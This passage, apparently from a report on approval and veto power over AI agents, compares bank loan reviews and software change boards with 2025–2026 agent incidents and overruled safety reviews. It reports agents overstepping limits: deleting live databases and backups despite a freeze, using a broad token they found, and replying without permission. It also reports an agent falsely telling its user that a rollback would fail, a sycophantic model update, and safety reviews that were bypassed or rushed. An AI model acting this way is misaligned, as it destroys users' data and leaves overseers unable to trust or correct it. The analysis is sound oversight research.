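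Loan officers in the mortgage study might have cheated by adjusting the figures until an application no longer needed approval. Berg and Puri (2013) documented similar behavior where loans depended on a score alone. Officers entered the data repeatedly to get applications over the cut-off, and the loans with more attempts defaulted more often. In the mortgage study, Berg could see the first figures each officer entered and sorted the loans by those instead. The estimated benefit shrank slightly but remained large. If a company sends only "high-risk" agents to its CISO, people will probably adjust some of their answers on the form that decides which agents are high-risk in order to avoid review.

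The risk managers needed only decent judgment to produce this surprisingly large effect, even though they approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose that 5 out of 100 risky borrowers would default. If the risk manager refuses 20 and 2.5% of the other 80 default, only two defaults remain. The 20 refused applications must then have included three of the five bad ones, a default rate of 15%.

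Some of the benefit may also come from people behaving better because they know a gatekeeper could refuse. In slides for a talk on the study, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives, and he rarely had to defeat a candidate because his presence made others more careful. The mortgage data give this some support, since the second check helped as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones. If risk managers were simply better judges, they should have helped more with the inexperienced officers.

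The bank's risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which was a crude solution to the problem of reviewers who gain nothing from saying yes. Such a commitment would have restrained the hypothetical security chief who rejected an agent with a 5% chance of failure, but a quota makes little sense in a month when most proposals are bad.

A study of one bank's mortgages can't show how much an approver would help with AI agents. The bank had tens of thousands of similar cases and learned within two years which approvals were mistakes, whereas the retailer has one refund agent.

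### Outside approval boards in software

Many companies require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the software team, to approve the team's changes before they go live. DORA, a research program now owned by Google, has surveyed software professionals about practices like this for years. One of its main measures is the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in the live service and need repair.

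Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the program's best-known result, from the 2018 book *Accelerate*. Approval by an outside body correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change failure rate. The book called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". In DORA's 2019 report, organizations with this kind of formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

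DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains how a board could do harm. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release many at once. A big release is harder to check, and when it breaks, it is harder to tell which change was responsible. DORA reports that its data support this account. It recommends that another developer review each change while the work is under way, that automatic tests and monitoring catch what the reviewer misses, and that changes flagged as high-risk get extra scrutiny. The board would coordinate teams and advise on large business trade-offs.

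DORA still advises that someone other than the person who made a change should approve it. It objects to reviewers who are far from the work, because they may not understand what a change will do. Following this advice would keep Fama and Jensen's separation of proposal from approval, but a colleague with the relevant knowledge would approve the change instead of a senior manager.

The evidence is weaker than the book's language. It consists of survey answers, and companies with old, fragile systems may be more likely to have boards. If those companies have no more failures than companies with sturdier systems, their boards might be preventing some failures without the correlation showing it. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on separate research, also found no relation between sending every change to a board and either failure rates or system availability. It did find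 a strong correlation between effective change management and availability, but this is somewhat circular, because people whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their process effective.

High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review of about one million software changes by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Approval boards passed more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in all of 2019. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of the rubber-stamping that critics allege, because the risk managers in Berg's study approved 80% of applications and still halved defaults. A full year without rejections is stronger evidence, unless teams were withdrawing their worst proposals before the meeting.

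### Why the two fields seem to disagree

Part of the explanation may be that banks worry about rare, enormous losses, while software teams deal with frequent, small failures. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 of them fail. If a board stops one change that would have taken the whole company offline for a week, the failure rate falls only from 10% to 9.9%. A survey would not detect that difference, though the board would have saved many times what it cost. DORA's results therefore can't show that boards are useless for preventing disasters.

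But the explanation doesn't fit the other studies. Mortgage defaults are frequent and individually small, and involving a second person halved them. The Dodd-Frank study found no reliable effect on tail risk, which covers about a dozen days every year rather than once-in-a-generation disasters. How the review worked seems to matter more than the size of the loss.

| | Risk managers in the mortgage study | The approval boards that DORA and Forrester criticize |
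|---|---|---|
| What they review | The riskiest 11% of applications | Often every change, whatever its risk |
| What they know | The full file, plus answers from the loan officer | Often little about the code |
| How long they take | Usually a day or two | Sometimes until a meeting every two weeks |
| What happens during the wait | The application stays the same | More changes pile up and go out together |

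An approval process for AI agents could resemble either column. FinCo's slow committees fit the right column. The process would be much closer to the left column if a CISO reviewed only the agents that can move money or customer data, got the test results with each request and answered in two days.

Agents resemble software more than mortgages in that the retailer may change its agent's instructions every week, while a mortgage's terms are fixed once the bank has lent the money. If each small edit has to wait for the CISO, staff will save up their edits and ship them in the large releases that DORA warns about. The CISO could approve the agent's permissions and spending limits and let a colleague of the developer review edits that stay within them.

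The banking studies used loan records and share prices, while DORA asked people about their own teams. Some of the apparent disagreement may disappear if someone applies Berg's method to software.

### More code for the same reviewers

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. DORA ran the survey in June and July 2025, with 5,000 respondents according to TechTarget. People who used more AI delivered more software, but their software was less stable. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to the growing volume of changes at companies that lack strong automated tests and quick feedback.

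DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns companies to budget for a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI-written code. It argues that testing and change approval must grow with the volume of code, because otherwise a developer who writes faster with an AI assistant only adds to the backlog awaiting manual security review.

*AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses workflow records from customers of Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The records show that "volume is up, quality is down" at every stage after the code is written. Faros presents this as a challenge to DORA's view that good engineering foundations offer protection. Both could be right if good foundations helped in 2025 but the volume has since become too much for them.

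Neither study compares teams that let a person refuse AI-written code with teams that don't. But more code means a longer queue for reviewers, and DORA's older research suggests such a queue would itself cause failures.

### IBM's 25% and the rank of security executives

IBM found that companies with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying mainly on manual oversight. This is the only one of these results that concerns AI agents directly, but it is also among the weakest. Companies in the survey averaged 54 agent incidents a year. If the two groups were the same size, a 25% gap would mean roughly 46 incidents a year at companies with built-in controls and 62 at the others.

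A reduction of sixteen incidents would be worthwhile, but the count depends on what each company notices. A built-in control that blocks a bad refund might leave nothing to report, which would exaggerate the benefit of built-in controls, or it might log an incident that a tired employee would have missed, which would hide the benefit. A count per company is also hard to interpret without the number of agents each company runs, and it gives a wrong $20 refund the same weight as a leaked customer database.

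More importantly, IBM compared two kinds of control and had no group without controls, so the figure can't show whether a person with a veto prevents incidents. It also isn't evidence against adding someone who can refuse the most dangerous agents.

A company with more than a thousand agents could run a much better test by copying Berg. It could lower the threshold at which agents need approval on a set date, say from a spending power of $10,000 a day to $5,000. It would then compare incidents among the newly covered agents with incidents among those just below the new threshold, before and after the change. It would need to keep the first version of every form.

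There is even less research on security executives. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a breach. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with a board-level technology committee were more likely to report one, mainly when the committee was new.

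These results needn't conflict. A new committee may help a company find and disclose breaches it would otherwise have missed, or the company may have created the committee because it was already under attack. Both studies can count only the breaches that companies reported. Neither tested whether a CISO should report to the chief executive or to the CIO, so a company making that choice has little evidence beyond Aebi and colleagues' 13 banks.

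### How approvers learn the wrong lesson

Even a reviewer with time, knowledge and authority can draw the wrong lessons from experience. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft to save time. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, and the mission survived only because of a lucky alignment with the sun. In a third, the same flaw caused the mission to fail.

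Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure, even though the manager had made the same decisions each time. Rating a fictional manager is easier than refusing a real colleague, so the experiment doesn't show how often judging by outcomes leads to a bad approval. But it suggests how a reviewer could gain confidence in an agent from events that should have worried her.

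People who supervise agents become more relaxed with practice, perhaps for good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, which resembles exchanging a veto for halt power. The study doesn't establish whether they caught more mistakes this way, and its findings may not apply to a manager responsible for fifty agents, whose job is harder than that of a programmer watching one.

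Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays a customer twice and the bank happens to reject the second payment as a duplicate. The monthly report shows no loss, and the head of customer service asks to raise the refund limit from $50 to $200. If the report listed the rejected payment as a near miss, the CISO would have a reason to refuse until someone found out why the agent paid twice.

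## Agent failures and who had allowed them

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents caused serious trouble for four organizations that were using them, and enough is public to tell roughly who had allowed it. In each case, somebody chose to use the agent for an ordinary task, but nobody seems to have decided that it should be able to do what it then did.

### A freeze the agent could ignore

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database, Tom's Hardware reports. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

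Lemkin therefore had a veto over every change, but only because he had asked for one in a conversation, and it worked only as long as the agent followed his instructions. The agent could still write to the live database because Replit's platform did not automatically separate it from the development database.

The agent also made the damage harder to repair by telling Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up. Someone who has to stop an agent and limit the damage needs a way to check what happened without asking the agent.

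Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With these changes, a customer who tells the agent not to change something no longer has to rely on it to follow the instruction. The automatic separation also protects customers who never thought to ask for it.

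### Amazon's two accounts of Kiro

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had a 13-hour outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, they said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

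Kiro normally needed two people's approval before deploying a change, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026). But it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it broader access than intended. On this account, Amazon had a stricter rule than most companies, and the agent bypassed it without anyone asking the two approvers.

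Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customers had inquired about the interruption. The Decoder quotes a spokesperson calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

Neither account disputes that someone had too much access or that an AI tool was involved, but it is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action by default, and that users configure what it may do. So either an engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request properly, or somebody had set Kiro not to ask. In the second case, an engineer would have decided how much freedom the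 agent had on a live system. Amazon's internal report might settle the question, but the company never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so an engineer who could previously get that access alone now needs a colleague to agree. DORA recommends a similar practice for software changes.

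Amazon blamed an unnamed engineer by calling the failure "user error." That term leaves out the managers who encouraged engineers to use such tools and the people who designed a system that let an agent inherit so much power.

### Did Amazon add a sign-off rule?

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

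The press also reported a new veto for senior engineers, who would have to sign off on every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The source was a briefing by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, points out that the meeting was a regular one and treats the sign-off rule as the real news. But Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

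Both sides may be describing the same policy. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents about temporary controls on roughly 335 critical retail systems, meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes. If those controls applied to all changes, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI even though its engineers needed more approvals than before. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit the reported wording of Treadwell's briefing, which mentions AI-assisted changes.

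If the rule existed, it was the clearest transfer of authority in any of these cases. It might have helped with the wiki incident, since an experienced engineer is more likely to notice outdated advice, but it would not have stopped a senior engineer from giving an agent too much access. Reviewers could also have run short of time, because Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October and AI tools tend to increase the number of changes waiting for review.

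Treadwell also wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon had therefore put the tools into wide use before settling the rules for using them. The website had already failed by the time Amazon was considering who should be able to refuse a change.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent at the software company PocketOS was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, with a model from Anthropic. According to Techzine, it had a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it on its own. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions at Railway, the cloud platform that hosted the company's data. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that the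 agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

Nobody could have stopped this agent in time. Even OpenAI's Control Room, which can take 35 seconds to halt a model, would have been too slow. Only precautions already in place could have worked, such as a token with fewer permissions, a waiting period before any deletion, or backups that the same token couldn't reach.

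Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the suppliers. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, he said his company had set everything up as they advise, and he called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they were built into the platform. When some social media users said he had given the agent too much access, he replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it.

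Crane has a point, because PocketOS had assigned the agent a task on a test system and does not seem to have given it this token for the job. His critics also have a point, because somebody had created the token and the agent was able to find it. That person may not have known that the token could delete the live database. A CISO who reviewed the deployment could easily have approved it, because the written description would have mentioned only a test system.

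Crane later posted that Railway had recovered the more recent data, so the permanent loss was smaller than it first appeared. The argument over blame didn't establish who at PocketOS should check an agent's credentials in future.

### Advice that someone followed at Meta

In a March 2026 incident at Meta, by contrast, the agent gave advice but did not itself change the systems that failed. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* relays a report by The Information that an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyze it. The agent responded without the colleague's permission. When an employee acted on the advice, large amounts of company data became visible to unauthorized engineers for more than two hours.

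Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the second-highest rating on its internal scale. According to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026), Meta said the data did not leak outside the company. The article describes a routine query to an internal agent and doesn't mention the colleague, so the exact sequence of events is somewhat uncertain.

The employee who followed the agent's advice had the authority to make the change and, in effect, the last veto over it, but apparently trusted the agent enough not to use it. A rule that a person must carry out every sensitive action would not have helped, because a person carried out this one, and neither would limits on the agent's access to data. Requiring a second engineer to approve any change that exposes user data might have prevented the leak, whether the bad idea came from an agent or a colleague.

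The incident led to a security review. Meta does not seem to have announced who, if anyone, gained or lost authority as a result.

### Is "human error" a good explanation?

| | Who started the agent | How it was able to cause harm | Whose approval was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin, a customer | The platform let it change the live database | Lemkin's, for each change |
| Amazon (Kiro) | Unnamed engineers | It inherited permissions that were too broad | Two people's, according to press reports |
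| PocketOS | PocketOS | It found a token with broad permissions | The company's, for anything outside the test system |
| Meta | An unnamed employee | Another employee followed its advice | The first employee's, for the reply |

Amazon's explanation, that a person made a mistake in granting access, fits the Kiro outage reasonably well. It also has some independent support in the PocketOS case, where *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security advisory company IANS, blames human design choices such as excessive access and fragile backups. The explanation is useful for preventing a repeat because permissions are easier to correct than a model's judgment.

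It fits the other two cases less well. At Replit, the mistake was in the supplier's design, and the customer had expressly forbidden the change. At Meta, the agent didn't need any access to the exposed data.

Even for Kiro, the explanation doesn't rule out that the agent made a difference. Many engineers have more access than they need but never delete anything important, because they hesitate before doing something drastic. Suppose 100 engineers can each delete a live system, and each does so by mistake once in 500 years of work on average. The company should expect one deletion every five years. If the engineers hand their work to agents that are ten times as likely to make the mistake, it should expect two a year. Correcting the permissions would prevent all of these deletions, so the company could truthfully blame access controls every time, even though nine out of ten would not have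 happened without the agents.

Nobody outside Amazon knows how often agents make such mistakes compared with people. The company told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it supplied no data, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer human error as the explanation. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter often critical of the company, mocks its distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice. The mockery is fair, but it doesn't show that Amazon is wrong about the rate.

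Who should have a veto depends on whether agents are more likely than employees to misuse excessive access. If they are, they should have less access than the people they work for, and somebody should have to approve each exception. If they aren't, the ordinary process for granting access to employees is enough, and an agent can safely work with its user's permissions.

### Less certain cases from later in 2026

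Reports of similar incidents continued after April, but most are harder to verify. In October, sources for the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet claimed that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*, and that the agent had deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical failure (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

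TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that a backup had also failed and that the premiere moved to 2027. TV4's phrase alone doesn't rule out an agent, because letting one into the server would also have been a human mistake. But *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports a plain denial that a rogue agent deleted the footage. Unless the newspaper's sources provide more evidence, this shouldn't count as an agent failure.

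Two other reports come from individual developers. In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, an article on a Russian security news site. In September, a developer alleged that Anthropic's coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. If these developers were working alone, each wanted the agent, was the only person who could refuse it, and suffered the loss. The incidents are a warning about how fast agents can do damage, but they don't show how an organization divides authority.

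Some failures only look like the work of agents. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) traces some of the November outages at several large organizations to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found. Those outages did not require an agent to go out of control. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) collects incidents from that summer that did involve agents, but mostly AI companies' models that broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

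### How these cases became public

Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on social media. Both were customers who could blame a supplier, so they had less reason to keep quiet than a company that could blame only itself. Unnamed insiders revealed the Kiro outage, and Amazon published its own account only to rebut the Financial Times. A news report revealed the Meta incident, and Meta then confirmed the report.

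Public collections of incidents have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database entry on Kiro includes press and blog accounts alongside Amazon's reply, so it adds little independent evidence. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, a company that sells data security software, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases show that such damage happens, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents were running and for how long.

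The true number is probably far higher. The 2,000 executives in the IBM survey reported an average of 54 agent incidents a year, which would total about 108,000 if they all worked for different companies. IBM counts many incidents that Cyera would leave out, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the published cases must be a small and unusual sample.

Public reports of agent failures favor dramatic incidents. A deleted database makes a good story, while an agent that overpays refunds by 2% for a year may never attract attention. Journalists are also more interested in a database deleted by an agent than in one deleted by a tired engineer, which makes agents look worse than people. Cases in which someone successfully refused a deployment hardly appear in these reports.

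Amazon could do more than most companies to fill this gap. It says it reviews its incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error. If it published how often people and agents with similar permissions had damaged live systems, outsiders could check whether Kiro's involvement was a coincidence. If it also published who had granted the access and whether anyone had approved the action, they could see how often someone had the power to veto the action but failed to stop it.

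## Cases in which safety staff were overruled

Some launches have gone ahead even though people responsible for safety objected or had a right to be consulted. The fullest record of such a case comes from a space shuttle launch in 1986, because investigators questioned most of the people involved within weeks. By contrast, hardly anyone seems to have objected before the agent failures at Replit, Amazon, PocketOS and Meta.

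### Challenger, January 1986

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, warned NASA that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints could seal badly in the cold. NASA launched the shuttle the next morning. The cold O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the boosters, hot gas leaked out, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

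The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that Thiokol's engineers learned on the afternoon of January 27 that the temperature at launch was expected to be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight gas had blown past a seal and left black soot. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

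On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program and signed its launch documents, said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA managers who supervised the boosters, objected. Hardy said he was appalled. Mulloy said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch.

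But Hardy also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had an effective veto, and at that point only had to repeat its advice to stop the launch. Its managers would decide how to use the veto, and its engineers could only advise.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, used sketches and photographs to argue against launching until they realized they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch. When Kilminster read the recommendation to NASA, Hardy asked for it in writing. Another NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

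Lund later struggled to explain why he had changed his mind. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that its rockets were ready. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger because he didn't have the test data, which he had been trying to get since October.

The burden of proof can decide a case like this even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose the engineers had put the chance of disaster at 20%. The shuttle would stay on the ground if NASA launched only when the chance was below 1%, but it would fly if NASA delayed only when engineers were 95% sure of disaster. The same is true for any estimate between 1% and 95%.

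The 53-degree limit may also have hurt the engineers' case. On a shorter call before dinner, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which would have delayed the launch by only a few hours. The limit would have restricted every winter launch, and Mulloy could attack it as unreasonable. The afternoon might still have been too cold, but NASA would have found such a short delay harder to refuse.

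Nobody asked the officials above Mulloy to decide whether Thiokol's objections should stop the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, and discussed the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered that problem resolved at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and NASA's head of space flight all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. His claim is believable, even though he made it after the accident, because NASA had called off a launch for crosswinds that same day.

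An earlier safeguard had also failed. After a flight in 1985 damaged a backup seal, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Neither Aldrich nor the head of space flight knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol were by then treating the fault in the joint as an acceptable risk. Each time a damaged seal held, the next flight looked safer, much as a near miss reassured participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment.

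In the managers' defense, gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold wasn't obvious, and in tests an O-ring had sealed even with large pieces cut out of it. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Even Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. But with seven lives at risk, inconclusive data were a good reason to wait a day. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

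The engineers were alarmed before Challenger launched. Bob Ebeling had called Thiokol's first meeting about the cold. According to a recollection carried by The Public's Radio for the disaster's fortieth anniversary, he beat his hands on a car dashboard before the launch and said that everyone was going to die.

### GPT-4 in India, 2022

In 2022 Microsoft was adding OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, to its search engine, Bing. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board for decisions about deploying models. Microsoft says they set up the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their "first release or downstream deployment". Testing a model on real search users would seem to require such a review.

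Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the fullest account, an investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. The board had the formal authority to review the test, but Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start without anyone else's help. Nobody on the board seems to have controlled a step like the one at the retailer, where an administrator has to create an account before the refund agent can pay anyone.

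Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It later told The New York Times that the tests had included results from an early version, and that the board had approved them only afterwards. It is harder for a board to stop a test already under way than to refuse to let one start.

That November, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those that alarmed American users of the new Bing three months later. It is also unclear which model wrote them, since Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing chat in India with earlier models since late 2020. A review might not have predicted such replies, but it could have required someone to look for them before the wider launch.

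OpenAI's advice didn't stop that launch either. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange replies, and that Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft's best answer came from Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, who said, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes this remark to criticize it. The remark is a fair argument for a small trial of a search chatbot, which the company can switch off, but it doesn't explain why the safety board couldn't have approved the trial first.

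OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that chief executive Sam Altman didn't tell them about the Indian test. He told them that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner has since said Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". The directors fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

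In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave similar testimony. In SarkariForms' account, Altman wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had told him GPT-4 Turbo could launch in India without a review. That account may have merged two episodes, since GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the Indian test.

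Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony like this to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Musk also owns a competitor, so some wariness about the testimony is sensible. But Murati is not an obvious enemy of Altman, since she supported his return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart. If her account is right, a safety board can lose its power over a model before it meets, because somebody else decides which models it needs to review.

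### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had announced the year before. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, some safety staff felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints.

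The testers could complain and report their results, but they had no power to move the date. OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a shortage of time lowers E, the chance that the superior learns what a project is worth, without changing anyone's formal right to decide.

One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that it was not the best way to do them and the team did not want to do it again.

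The team had also rehearsed the tests and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders, including Murati, that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was a clever precaution because it would have let OpenAI reject the newest version and still hold its launch and party.

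Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that a week was long enough for the review. Suppose a model like this has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a full review would catch 90% of dangerous models and a hurried one 60%. Hurrying then raises the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 0.2% to 0.8%. The launch will almost certainly go well even after a hurried review, so the people who shortened the review will conclude that they were right.

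### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI overruled some of its testers when it released a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. It then published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, but it also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

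Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Their informal trials could not block a release. OpenAI had other tests that could, but these mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI considered withholding it on the testers' word alone but decided to launch, which it now says was "the wrong call."

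Commentators disagree about the main mistake. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks it was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the experts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* gives more weight to OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

Willison's criticism seems stronger, because the user trial had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. It then checked the result by measuring whether users liked it, and only the testers judged the model by a different standard.

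But the testers' warnings were also vague. They were mostly about tone and style, and no tester had flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five, following their advice would have blocked every one. OpenAI hasn't published how often their unease was unfounded.

OpenAI could also undo this decision, unlike NASA. By Sunday, April 27, it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. An organization can reasonably demand less proof of safety for something it can withdraw in a few days, as long as someone is watching closely. But OpenAI could not take back any advice people had already followed.

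OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or flaws in a model's personality, even when metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. This gives testers' objections formal weight they didn't have before, but testers still have no veto, because OpenAI did not specify who decides when an impression is serious enough to block a launch.

### Replacing the reviewers

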